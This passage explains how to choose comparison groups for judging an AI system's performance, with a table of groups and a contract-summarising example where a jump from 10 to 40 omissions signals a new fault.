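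Comparing models with one another avoids comparing them with humans but requires a population of models. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on what that population is. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many came from a few original models, so counting each as an independent individual would exaggerate the sample size. Some researchers treat a model as one individual, while others treat it as a population because its answers vary with the prompt.

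An analyst may not need one population for every purpose, because different comparisons answer different questions:

| Comparison group | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|
| Lawyers summarising the same contracts | Is the system good enough for the job? |
| Other current models | Is this a common limitation? |
| The same system a month earlier | Has something changed? |
| The same model version in different software | Is the problem in the model or the software around it? |

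The system's own earlier results are usually the most useful norm for finding a new fault. In the contract example, the 40 omissions suggested a fault because the same system had made only 10 one month earlier. If it had made 38, the cause would probably be a long-standing limitation, and looking for a newly broken part would be unlikely to help, however well lawyers did on the same contracts.
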